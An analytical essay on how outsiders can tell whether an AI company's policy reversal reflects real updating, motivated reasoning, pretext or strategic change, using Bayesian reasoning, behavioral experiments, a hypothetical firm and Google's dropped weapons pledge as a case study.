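# Tests for Telling Genuine Changes of View from Motivated Reasoning at AI Companies

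## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard

AI companies take public positions on questions in which they have a stake, such as whether to seek profit, publish their models, work for armed forces or pause development if the risks grow, and whether governments should regulate them. AI companies have reversed themselves on each of these questions. A reversal is a change in a company's stated position or commitment that contradicts what it said before. The company usually explains the change in public, and this stated reason is usually that it has learned something. Often the new position also brings the company money, market position, legal safety or political favor. Such a gain is an incentive to adopt the new view whether or not the view is right.

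A regulator, a customer or a prospective employee may need to know whether to believe a company's explanation for a reversal. They can list the possible reasons for it, work out what evidence to expect if each were true, and look for that evidence. This is slower than taking the company at its word or treating every profitable change as cynical, but it is more reliable, because a company can publish any explanation it likes and some of what companies learn happens to be good for business.

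### Four histories behind one announcement

A hypothetical company, Larch, promises in its first year never to sell its models to armed forces. Four years later it signs a defense contract worth a fifth of its revenue and announces that it now believes democracies will be less safe if the best AI companies stay out of defense. Outsiders see only the promise, the contract and the announcement, which at least four different histories could have produced.

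One is updating, which means changing a view because of new evidence or argument, by as much as the evidence warrants. Larch's policy team had assumed that no hostile state would field AI targeting systems for another decade. Then reports from two wars described such systems in use, and the team checked the reports and dropped the assumption. If the reports had supported the assumption, Larch would have kept its promise and turned down the money.

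Another is motivated reasoning, which means coming to sincerely believe something because one wants it to be true, by searching for or weighing evidence in a biased way. In this history Larch is short of cash. The same team reads the same reports and consults four outside experts. Three have doubts, but the team gives more weight to the fourth, whom it finds unusually thoughtful. Nobody lies, and everyone involved believes the conclusion by the day of the announcement.

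*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath 2018) describes three habits that produce this result. People look for information where they expect it to agree with them, rate information as weaker the further it lies from what they already think, and work harder to find counterarguments to unwelcome information. Motivated reasoning about one belief can also distort related beliefs. For example, someone who wants to think well of a politician has a reason to think badly of the newspapers that criticize that politician. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little) builds this example into a formal model. A company that wants to see itself as careful might likewise come to regard its critics as uninformed or its rivals as reckless.

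Asking people whether they mean a conclusion does not help, because people who reach it through motivated reasoning sincerely believe it. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, models motivated reasoning as an unconscious decision in two stages. The mind first estimates how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence. It then weighs what the person stands to gain or lose by accepting each one, and the hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the conscious belief. In one of Rigoli's examples, a hypothesis has only a 20% probability on the evidence. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the rival hypothesis is worth only 2, the person sincerely believes the less probable one. Rigoli gives the head of an oil company thinking about climate change as an example of someone with a great deal at stake.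 The model is a theory of how motivation could shape belief, and Rigoli grants that many researchers still doubt that it does.

A pretext is a stated reason that the speaker does not believe is the real one. Larch's chief executive tells the board that the payroll money runs out in spring and that the defense ministry pays as soon as a contract is signed. The communications staff then look for a justification that will sound good, and choose the safety of democracies. Even if the claim about democracies is true, it is a pretext, because it played no part in the decision and the people who announced it know that.

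The last case is strategic change, in which a company acts differently because its circumstances have changed, though its beliefs and goals have not. Suppose Larch never thought military work was wrong in itself. It refused such work because its three main rivals also refused, and their joint refusal kept the technology out of weapons. Two of the rivals have since signed contracts, so Larch's refusal no longer achieves anything. If Larch gave this as its reason for changing course, it would not be hiding a motive.

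But Larch did not say so. It claimed to have learned a lesson about democracies, so this history combines a strategic change with a pretext. The four explanations can also mix in other ways. Real evidence might justify moving a belief by ten percentage points, and wishful thinking might move it another thirty. An outsider therefore often has to judge how much each explanation contributed, which affects what to expect from the company later. A company that updated on evidence should change back if the evidence turns. One that reasoned from desire will probably follow the next incentive and feel sincere about that too. If Larch's change was strategic, it would return to its old promise once its rivals returned to theirs.

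### Observational equivalence

Even a complete record of what Larch's leaders believed before and after the reversal would not be enough to tell whether the change was biased. Lack of access to their beliefs is therefore only part of the difficulty.

The reason lies in Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

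The prior odds are how strongly one favors a claim over its rival before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly one favors it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

Suppose Larch's leaders at first gave a 30% chance to the claim that military work makes the world safer, and later gave it 60%. Their odds rose from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. If the evidence they met had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, it justified exactly that change. If its ratio was 1, something other than the evidence caused the whole change. An observer who knows only the two probabilities cannot tell which happened, because that depends on how strong the evidence was.

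In a standard model of motivated belief, a preference can change a person's beliefs in exactly the way evidence would. *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Andrew Little, 2022) describes a person who trades off accuracy against the pleasure of believing certain things. The best compromise is to multiply the probability of each possibility by e^v, where v measures how much the person likes believing it, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule does the same thing, except that it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the evidence under that possibility. A preference that multiplies the odds by 3.5 therefore produces the same change in belief as evidence that multiplies them by 3.5, and so does a preference that multiplies them by 2 combined with evidence that multiplies them by 1.75.

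Researchers call this the problem of observational equivalence. People who think something very likely because they want it to be true respond to new information similarly to people who think it very likely because of what they have already seen. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace the difficulty back at least to Jonathan Koehler's 1993 paper on how prior beliefs influence scientists' judgments of evidence quality. Little's 2025 article *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* treats the problem formally, and Little and Nunnari build on it.

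Druckman and McGrath imagine a climate skeptic who reads a scientific report on human-caused warming and a news article calling the warming a hoax, then dismisses the report and accepts the article. The skeptic may be protecting a cherished belief, or may honestly want the truth but have little trust in scientists and a good deal in that news outlet. Both motives lead to the same conclusion. Selective reading is just as ambiguous, because people tend to find sources credible when those sources share their views, and an honest inquirer consults credible sources. Larch's preference for the fourth expert is suspicious, but that expert may have been the best.

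Neither changing one's mind nor refusing to change it proves that a person is engaged in motivated reasoning. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) argues that when a source contradicts much of what a person knows about a subject, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* defines motivated reasoning as letting a predisposition determine the likelihood ratio one assigns to new evidence. Keeping the same view isn't enough to show this, because a strong prior would also lead a person to keep it. An AI company that dismisses a critical report may be reasoning badly, or it may know something about the report's quality.

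The equivalence has limits, because some patterns of motivated belief have no Bayesian counterpart, as Bronnikov (2025) notes in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, which extends Little's model. For instance, a person may care about holding a particular spread of probabilities rather than about the world being a certain way, though Bronnikov finds that case less plausible. In his main model, the gap between the honest belief and the motivated one grows with uncertainty and shrinks with precise evidence. Questions such as whether a pause would make AI safer are among the most uncertain in policy, so wishes can shift beliefs about them a great deal.

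### An experiment that removes the evidence

A researcher can avoid the problem of an unknown likelihood ratio by building a situation in which the ratio is known. Michael Thaler (2022) did this in *The Fake News Effect* with about 1,000 people in the United States. Participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as how crime changed under President Obama, by giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Thaler then showed them a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from one of two sources chosen at random, one always right and the other always wrong. Participants were not told which source they had, and had to estimate the chance that it was the truthful one.

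To a Bayesian, the message is worthless for that task. Someone who has named the midpoint of their own beliefs thinks "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be correct. The truthful source therefore has a one-half chance of sending "higher", and the false source, which sends "higher" whenever the answer is lower, has a one-half chance as well. The likelihood ratio is 1. Thaler's model makes the logic explicit by taking logarithms, so that multiplication becomes addition:

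log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + (susceptibility × motive)

For a perfect Bayesian, susceptibility is zero, so the last term vanishes. In the experiment, the middle term vanishes too, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Any remaining movement must come from motive or unmotivated error. Thaler used politically neutral questions to check for such errors.

Participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. The 9-point difference is clear evidence that the bias exists, but the distortion is modest. Participants also had no financial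 stake in which party's version was true, so the result does not directly estimate how biased an executive would be when their company depends on the answer.

Nobody can run this experiment on an AI company. News about rivals, risks or wars carries real information, so the middle term in the equation is never zero, and nobody knows its size. Companies also do not publish the midpoint of their beliefs before each piece of news arrives. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a valid test has to manipulate the motive experimentally. Outsiders cannot do that to AI companies. They would have to, for example, give defense contracts to a random half of the industry and compare what the two halves come to believe. Little and Nunnari describe a similar problem in politics, where information seldom comes with a known probability of being correct.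 They work around it by varying the order in which people learn things.

The common assumption that very clever people are especially good at talking themselves into things is a weak reason to suspect AI companies of motivated reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared people's revised beliefs on partisan questions with an unbiased benchmark and found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. The more analytic participants ended up closer to the benchmark.

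### The outsider's own odds

Only circumstantial evidence remains. The odds form of Bayes' rule works as well for the outsider as it does for Larch, but the claim being tested is now about Larch itself.

Suppose an outsider begins with even odds between motivated reasoning and updating. The outsider estimates that perhaps 40% of companies in Larch's position would make a profitable reversal if they reasoned from desire, and 20% if they followed the evidence. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and the odds of motivated reasoning rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. That justifies suspicion and further questions, but an outsider who condemned every such company would be wrong about a third of the time.

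The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. An outsider who initially thought updating four times as likely as motivated reasoning would move from 1:4 to 1:2 odds of motivated reasoning, which is still only a 33% probability. Research offers limited help in choosing the starting odds. Little and Nunnari found no sign of motivated reasoning among people who only evaluated ballot measures with party endorsements attached, but clear signs of it among people assigned to argue a side. Executives who defend their company's positions in public look more like the second group, though a survey task is very different from running a company.

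The 67% also comes from comparing only two explanations. Pretext and strategic change predict profitable reversals too. If all four explanations start at 25%, and a profitable reversal is twice as likely under each of the other three as under updating, then seeing one lowers the probability of updating to one seventh, about 14%, and raises each of the others to about 29%. The reversal gives the outsider more reason to doubt the official explanation but doesn't help the outsider choose among the other three.

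The announcement itself is very weak evidence of why a company changed its position. A company that updated will say that it learned something. One that reasoned from desire will say the same because it believes it did, and one using a pretext will say it to hide its real reason. Since all three would make this statement, its likelihood ratio among them is close to 1. Useful evidence must be considerably more probable under one explanation than another. Several pieces of such evidence can move the odds further than any single one, provided they are not the same fact counted repeatedly.

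### What it means for a company to believe something

The discussion so far treats Larch as if it had one mind. Little, Mack and Pepinsky treat political parties the same way in *Biased learning from elections*. In their model, a party that wants to believe voters' preferences are close to its own can read a poor result as a sign that the election was unfair. This simplification is reasonable when an organization acts as a unit, but it is risky when judging whether a stated reason was sincere, because founders, directors, staff and investors may hold different views and want different things.

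In the Larch story, a founder might have changed her mind because of the war reports while an investor pressed for the contract because of the revenue, and a press officer who believed neither argument might have written the announcement. "Larch updated" would then be true only of the founder. One workable convention is that a company believes something when the people who make the decision accept it and the company plans on it in its budgets, hiring and contracts. A blog post by an enthusiastic researcher or a dissenting memo from someone without a vote does not meet that standard, though either may still be evidence of what the decision-makers knew.

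Even the people who make a company's decision may not all share the reasons the company gives for it. Suppose three directors agree that Larch should take military work only if rivals will supply the technology anyway and Larch's involvement would make it safer. The first director accepts both claims, the second accepts only the claim about rivals, and the third accepts only the claim about safety. Each claim has a majority of two to one, yet two of the three directors oppose the contract. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. If management signs anyway and cites both claims, it can truthfully report that the board agreed with each, although only one director thought that together they justified the deal.

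A company can also reverse itself without anyone changing their mind. Say the board rejects the contract by four votes to three, one opponent retires, and an investor's nominee takes the seat. The next vote is four to three in favor. Every director is sincere, but none has learned anything, so a company statement that "we have come to see" would not be true of any of them. The same thing can happen gradually if employees who object to military work leave and the company promotes people who were always comfortable with it. The desire for a particular conclusion then affects who holds the positions without distorting anyone's reasoning. An outsider who asks only whether the chief executive is honest will miss this. They also need to ask who decided, whether the same people decided last time, and who chose the new ones.

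### What each test can separate

No single observation distinguishes all four explanations. For example, if a company says the same thing in private and in public, that is evidence against pretext but not against motivated reasoning, because people who have persuaded themselves also say the same thing in both places. The table shows what the main tests can do when they give a clear result.

| Question an outsider can ask | What a clear answer can separate | What it leaves open |
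|---|---|---|
| Did the change come before or after the incentive? | A change that came first favors updating over motivated reasoning and pretext | The company may have seen the incentive coming; a later change fits all four explanations |
| Did investors, regulators and the public hear the same thing? | Conflicting accounts favor pretext over sincere belief | Matching accounts fit updating, motivated reasoning and openly explained strategic change |
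| Has the company made an act against interest, giving up something it valued and could have kept? | A real sacrifice for the stated reason favors updating over motivated reasoning and pretext | The sacrifice may be a strategic purchase of reputation |
| Did the predictions implied by the stated reason come true? | A run of failures in the convenient direction favors motivated reasoning or pretext over updating | Honest forecasters miss, and a pretext can turn out to be accurate |
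| Does the company apply the principle when it hurts as well as when it helps? | Even-handed use favors updating over motivated reasoning and pretext | Selective use does not show whether the company noticed its own selectiveness |
| Did the company announce the change, or make a silent edit to a published policy without notice or explanation? | A silent edit weakens the claim that the company learned something it wanted to share | An announcement is cheap, and a sincere motivated reasoner will make one gladly |
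| Did the company publish a preannounced condition, a circumstance under which it would change course? | A specific condition that outsiders can see has occurred favors strategic change or planned updating over pretext | Vague conditions let the company decide when they apply |
| What do leaked memos, court documents and insiders show? | A different private reason exposes pretext; records of the deliberation may reveal strategic change | The memos of people who have convinced themselves can read like those of people who followed the evidence |

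## Whether the change came before or after the incentive

An incentive cannot have caused a change of view that came before it, unless someone anticipated the incentive. Outsiders usually can't measure how strong a company's evidence was, but they can often find out roughly what the company knew and what it stood to gain at a given time. The order in which facts arrive doesn't change the final belief of someone who weighs evidence honestly, but it can make a large difference for someone with a motive, and experimenters have measured how large.

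### Advisors who know which answer pays

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked participants to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only afterwards. By the time they gave their advice, both groups had the same information and the same incentive, so any difference in their recommendations had to come from when they learned about the commission.

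The advisors who learned about the commission early were more likely to favor the investment that paid it than those who learned late. The researchers attribute the gap to self-deception. An advisor who already knows about the commission can look for merits in that investment and still feel honest, while one who has already decided that the other investment is better can earn the commission only by going against her own opinion.

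The researchers also identified limits to how far advisors can deceive themselves. One likely limit is the strength of the case for the convenient answer, since an advisor who can find nothing good in the investment they are paid to recommend will struggle to believe in it.

AI companies will seldom run into that limit. Whether democracies are safer when the best AI companies take military work is a much more open question than which of two investments is better, and a company that wants the answer to be yes will find respectable reasons for it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to suspect any company that knew what it stood to gain before it looked at the evidence.

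Timing alone can't show whether a change of view was genuine. Advisors who knew about their commission early were more likely to give biased advice, but any one of them may still have recommended the investment that paid the commission because it looked better on its merits. Likewise, a company that reached a profitable conclusion after seeing the incentive might have reached the same conclusion if it had considered the question first. The effect could also be smaller in companies than in a lone advisor, because they have critics on staff and months to think, or larger, because they have far more at stake than a commission.

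### Evaluating and arguing

Little and Nunnari used the order of information to test for motivated reasoning about real ballot propositions. In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, each fact adds one term to a sum, so the order of the facts doesn't change the result. In their model, a motive makes people more likely to ignore unwelcome facts, but only those they learn after they have the motive. Suppose Larch's policy team starts at even odds and reads four reports. Two favor military work with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, and two count against it with a ratio of ½ each. If the team takes in all four, it ends where it began, at 50%. If it already knows about the defense contract and dismisses one of the unwelcome reports, it ends at odds of 2:1, or 67%.

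In the first study, 1,500 Americans saw which politicians supported a proposition and read a reason for or against it, in random order. An endorsement from the participant's own party raised support by nearly 12 percentage points compared with one from the other party. The endorsement had no more influence when participants saw it before the reason than when they saw it after. The estimated effect of seeing it first was slightly negative, and the data make a positive effect of even one point unlikely. The difference in support therefore seems to come from participants treating their party's opinion as information, rather than from partisan bias.

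In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each proposition, with a bonus for being persuasive. Among participants who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, those arguing in favor were about 7 points more supportive afterward than those arguing against. Among participants who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. An exploratory analysis suggests that about half of the extra gap developed while people were reading. The researchers found no clear sign that people forgot the facts that didn't suit them, so the bias probably came more from how much weight they gave each fact.

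This suggests that, at companies, having to defend an employer's position is a stronger ground for suspicion than loyalty to the employer. It therefore helps to know who read the evidence and what their job was at the time. A policy chief who was already arguing the company's case to legislators resembles the participants who knew their side early, while a research team with no position to defend is more like the people in the first study. The comparison is loose because the participants were online and judged fairly neutral propositions. Little and Nunnari suspect that political professionals are more prone to the bias than voters, but they leave this conjecture for others to test.

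Reading the evidence first only partly protected participants, since having to argue still moved them by 7 points. A company may have even less protection. In the model, people are assumed not to fully reconsider old facts once they acquire a motive, but when the defense ministry calls, a company can ask for a second review of reports it found unpersuasive the year before. It can often also choose whether to look at the evidence or the offer first.

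### Four dates

To use these results on a real reversal, an outsider needs four dates.

The evidence date is when the facts behind the stated reason became available to the company. If the company names a particular report or event, the date is easy to find. If it says only that the world has changed, an outsider must work out which facts would have to be new for the reason to make sense, and when those facts became public.

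The incentive date is when the people in charge could first see a specific gain from changing position. This is usually earlier than the date on a contract, because a company can learn that money is available from a published call for bids, a rival's deal or a new budget line.

The view date is the date when the decision-makers changed their minds. Outsiders rarely know it, and if the stated reason was purely a pretext, there may be no such date, because nobody came to believe that reason.

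The announcement date is when the company told the public or changed the published text. Archived web pages often show this date to within a few days.

The first three dates can fall in six orders.

| Order | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Evidence, view, incentive | Favors updating, if nobody foresaw the incentive |
| Evidence, incentive, view | The evidence alone did not move the company. Favors motivated reasoning, pretext or strategic change, and more strongly the longer the company had the evidence without acting |
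| Incentive, evidence, view | Ambiguous. The company was in the position of the advisors who knew about the commission early, and some of those might have given the same advice anyway |
| Incentive, view, evidence | The stated evidence cannot have caused the change. Favors pretext, or a justification that people found later and sincerely believe |
| View, evidence, incentive | Neither caused the change. Suggests another cause, such as new directors, or an early hint of the evidence or the incentive |
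| View, incentive, evidence | As in the row above, and the stated reason is false as an account of why the view changed |

The length of the gap between the dates matters as well as their order. If Larch's team dropped its assumption about hostile states in March and the ministry first called in November, the change came eight months before the incentive. If the gap is only two days, an error in either date could reverse the order. Courts also consider this kind of gap, and can treat a firing soon after an employee's complaint as evidence of retaliation.

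A sincere change of view can still mislead people if the company delays announcing it, so the delay needs separate examination. Suppose Larch's leaders honestly changed their minds in March but kept the old promise on the website until they had signed the contract in December. For nine months, customers and employees would have relied on a promise that the leaders no longer believed in.

### Google's weapons pledge

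Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. A letter from three senators (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) quotes all four. One covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and another covered surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Kelleher (2018) pointed out that it was unclear which weapons the phrase "principal purpose" covered. Google could therefore do much military work without breaking the pledge.

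The announcement date is the easiest to establish. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the four prohibitions were still on Google's page on January 30, 2025. Google removed them on February 4.

Google published its stated reason the same day in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7 and other bodies had since published common standards. They also described a global competition for AI leadership in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They did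 not mention the deleted pledges. The following week, HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, had explained the change to employees by saying that "a lot has changed since 2018".

Neither explanation mentions a specific event, so the evidence has to be dated from the public record. In July 2017, eleven months before Google made the pledge, China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and ChatGPT made AI a mass product at the end of that year. Most of what Google described was therefore at least two years old by February 2025, and the competition with China was older than the pledge. Manyika and Hassabis did not cite the one possible piece of recent evidence, which was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release on January 20, 2025 of R1, a model that came close to the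 best American ones.

An outsider might date the incentive to July 14, 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The paperwork that Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* shows that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google had removed its pledge 160 days before the announcement. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work on April 27, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). By these dates, the change came well before the incentive, and Google would pass the test.

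But Google knew about the money in defense long before any of these deals. In 2018 it gave up a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles (CNN, 2025). The senators' letter cites a *Wired* article from November 2021 about Google's return to Pentagon work. When Google removed the pledge, it already had a place in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion Pentagon program, and EMARKETER's *Google reverses DEI commitments as it expands government ties* describes Google as wanting to expand its government contracts. OpenAI had edited its own rule on military use the year before, and The Decoder's *Google signals openness to AI defense contracts, dropping previous restrictions* describes Google as joining other major AI companies that already worked with defense contractors.

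The incentive also grew in the weeks before the change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration on January 20, about two weeks before the change, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The week of the change, Google also dropped its diversity hiring goals in response to new rules for government contractors, according to Liedtke's *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (2025). This shows that managers were adjusting company policy that week with government business in mind, though it does not show why Google changed its AI Principles.

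It is not known when Google's leaders changed their view. Most plausibly, they did so after the incentive and most of the evidence had both been in place for years, which fits the second and third rows of the table. Nothing on the public record supports the order that would favor Google, in which its leaders changed their minds before they could see a gain.

A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence from timing can be. Suppose a company following slowly accumulating evidence was equally likely to drop the pledge in any of 24 months, or about 4% per month, while a company following its incentives had a 20% chance of dropping it in the first month of a new administration. A change in that month would then have a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favor of incentives. But a company following its incentives would have had other tempting moments, such as the month after the election or the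 month after a rival signed a contract. If there were five such months, all equally likely, and a 60% chance that it would choose one of them, each would have a 12% chance and the ratio would fall to about 3. Someone who began with even odds would end at 3 to 1 in favor of incentives. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why an outsider should count all the dates that would have looked suspicious before drawing a conclusion from one of them.

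The same test applies to the pledge Google made in 2018. According to CNN, more than 4,000 employees had signed a petition against building warfare technology, and about a dozen had resigned. The pledge came after this protest, and keeping engineers is also an incentive. If Google made the promise partly to calm its staff, dropping it once that pressure had eased would be a strategic change, and its leaders need not have learned anything about geopolitics. Later events fit this reading. Fortune (2026), comparing the two protests, reported that management did not give in when close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal in 2026. But the pledge had been gone for more than a year by then, so this is only indirect evidence of what managers thought in early 2025.

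In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. This counts in Google's favor, because it would probably have stayed in if it had removed the pledge simply to take any weapons contract on offer. The timing of the removal makes it less likely that new evidence alone changed Google's mind, but it can't show whether the rest was wishful thinking, calculation or a cover story.

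### Where the dates mislead

The Google case shows how badly the test goes wrong when a company anticipates an incentive. A company that expects a ministry to start buying next year has a reason to change its views this year. Dating the incentive from the contract would clear companies that plan ahead, because their views changed first. Using an earlier date corrects this, but an outsider who looks back far enough can always find some hint of money, and then no company could pass. A fair rule is to require a specific, dated sign of the incentive that the decision-makers probably saw, such as a call for bids in the company's own line of business, rather than a general belief that armies have large budgets.

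The order of events tells an outsider nothing when the incentive has existed since the company was founded. Every AI company has always been able to earn more by dropping a restriction, so the profit incentive comes before every change of view. An outsider can instead check whether the view changed when the potential gain rose sharply, or compare companies. News about a war reaches all of them at once, so if only those with a chance at defense contracts find it persuasive, the contracts probably explain the difference. This comparison works poorly when every company has the same incentive, as in July 2025, when four leading companies received defense awards with the same maximum value.

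Even a perfect experiment can fail to detect a motive that was there from the start. Little and Nunnari note that if wishes shape only a person's starting beliefs, and not how they treat later facts, the order of information has no effect. A founder who always wanted to believe that her company would be good for the world could respond to every new report exactly as a Bayesian would. Little and Nunnari find this kind of bias less worrying in the long run, because people with different starting beliefs come to agree once they have enough information. On questions such as whether a pause would make AI safer, a company might have to decide before there is enough information.

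In other cases the evidence and the incentive arrive together, sometimes in the same event. A war can show that democracies need better defenses and also lead a defense ministry to spend more. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the inauguration, so a Google executive who changed his mind that week could have been responding to either. When dates can't separate the two, it sometimes helps to check how much of the change the evidence would justify. A strong Chinese model is a reason to think competition has become more serious, and perhaps to help one's own government with defense. It is a much weaker reason to drop a promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms, yet Google removed that promise on the same day as its pledge on weapons.

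The hardest date to find is when the company's decision-makers came to believe the stated reason for the change, if they ever did. Outsiders can at least set limits on it. The decision-makers would normally have come to believe the reason before they announced the change, and probably did not yet believe it when one of them last defended the old position in person. An old web page is poor evidence that they still held the old position, since it may only mean that nobody had edited the page. Bids, job advertisements and the hiring of former defense officials are better guides to the timing, because companies often start preparing for new work before they change their published rules.

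Employees may not know when their company's view changed either. Alex Turner, a researcher who tried from the inside to stop Google's 2026 classified deal, writes in the memoir *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior management insisted Google would not give in, and that Google then signed quietly. Turner also writes that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". If Hassabis meant to include the 2025 revision, then by his account there was no change of view to put a date on.

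Emails or minutes from the time are better evidence of when a company changed its mind than any later recollection. A company that wants credit for learning has a reason to give an early date, and people who have persuaded themselves of the new position may honestly remember doubting the old one for years.

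## Whether investors, regulators and the public heard the same thing

When the dates don't show why a company changed its mind, an outsider can compare what it told different people at about the same time. Larch would like to tell investors that military contracts pay well, legislators that it took the work for the sake of democracy, and its engineers that the work is mostly logistics. If Larch's leaders really acted because democracies need better defenses, they should give that reason to all three groups, in different words, because the company's plans depend on it. If they give it only in speeches to legislators, it probably did not drive the decision.

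### Talking to two audiences

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that require no sacrifice, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models when listeners should believe such claims. In the model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, and two listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, one suited to each possibility, and the speaker gains or loses by their choices. A listener should believe the speaker only if the speaker would not gain by lying, whichever thing is true.

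Suppose Larch knows whether its next model is powerful or ordinary. It wants investors to think the model is powerful, so that they pay more for shares, and regulators to think it is ordinary, so that they leave the company alone. The numbers below are how much Larch gains by telling the truth instead of lying.

| The model is really | Investors alone | Regulators alone | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
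| Powerful | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Ordinary | −3 | +4 | +1 |

In private, Larch would tell investors that an ordinary model is powerful and tell regulators that a powerful model is ordinary, so both should ignore what it says. In public, Larch does better by telling the truth whether its model is ordinary or powerful, so everyone can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands from its union, and so has reasons to lie in opposite directions.

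A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Suppose investors punish exaggeration, so that the −3 becomes +1 and Larch would be truthful with them in private, but strict rules would cost it 6 instead of 2. In public, admitting to a powerful model now brings 5 − 6 = −1, so Larch would deny it. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Their example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it. An outsider who finds conflicting public and private accounts therefore can't assume which one is false, because that depends on what each audience could do to the company.

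A speaker sometimes does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom will stay as long as neither knows who will get it. A company that tells everyone AI has great benefits and serious risks may be in the same position, so silence and vagueness are worth recording.

In a laboratory version of the game, Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that adding a second audience changed communication with the first. But the theory assumes the speaker knows the truth and ignores reputation, so it does not cover leaders who have convinced themselves of a convenient view.

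### Making the comparison

The outsider first chooses one proposition that somebody might deny, such as "Larch's next model could help a novice make a biological weapon." "Larch takes safety seriously" would not work, because no company tells any audience the opposite. The outsider then collects dated statements to each audience from the same period, using a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking every advertisement in one newspaper, because selective quotation can make any company seem to contradict itself. Two people separately code each statement as affirming, denying or not addressing the proposition, and check how often they agree.

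Telling a contradiction from a difference of emphasis takes more judgment. Two statements contradict each other if nobody could honestly believe both at once. A company that gives investors ten pages on revenue and legislators ten pages on safety has only changed the emphasis, which is normal. A harder case is selective silence, in which a company tells one audience something but doesn't tell another that would have acted differently had it known. It also matters who spoke, because a lobbyist and a scientist at the same company may sincerely disagree.

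### ExxonMobil's scientists and its advertisements

The best model for such a study is Supran and Oreskes (2017), *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, which coded whether each of 187 documents acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and human-caused. The most public documents were advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces) in *The New York Times*.

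Because doubt can be honest, the two researchers excused any doubt up to 1990 that warming was real, and any doubt up to 1995 that humans caused it. The United Nations' climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years. One researcher coded every document. Both independently coded a random sample of 36, and they agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged real, human-caused warming |
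|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public. They also found that employees discussed the risk of stranded assets (oil and gas the company might never be able to sell) in 24 documents, but the company never mentioned it in the advertorials.

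The figure for internal documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because without the allowance for early doubt, only 17% acknowledge warming outright and 61% are mixed. Most of these documents also predate the advertorials, so the company could in principle have grown more skeptical in between, although the evidence for warming was getting stronger. The peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison, because company scientists were acknowledging warming in them during the same years that the company cast doubt on it in advertorials.

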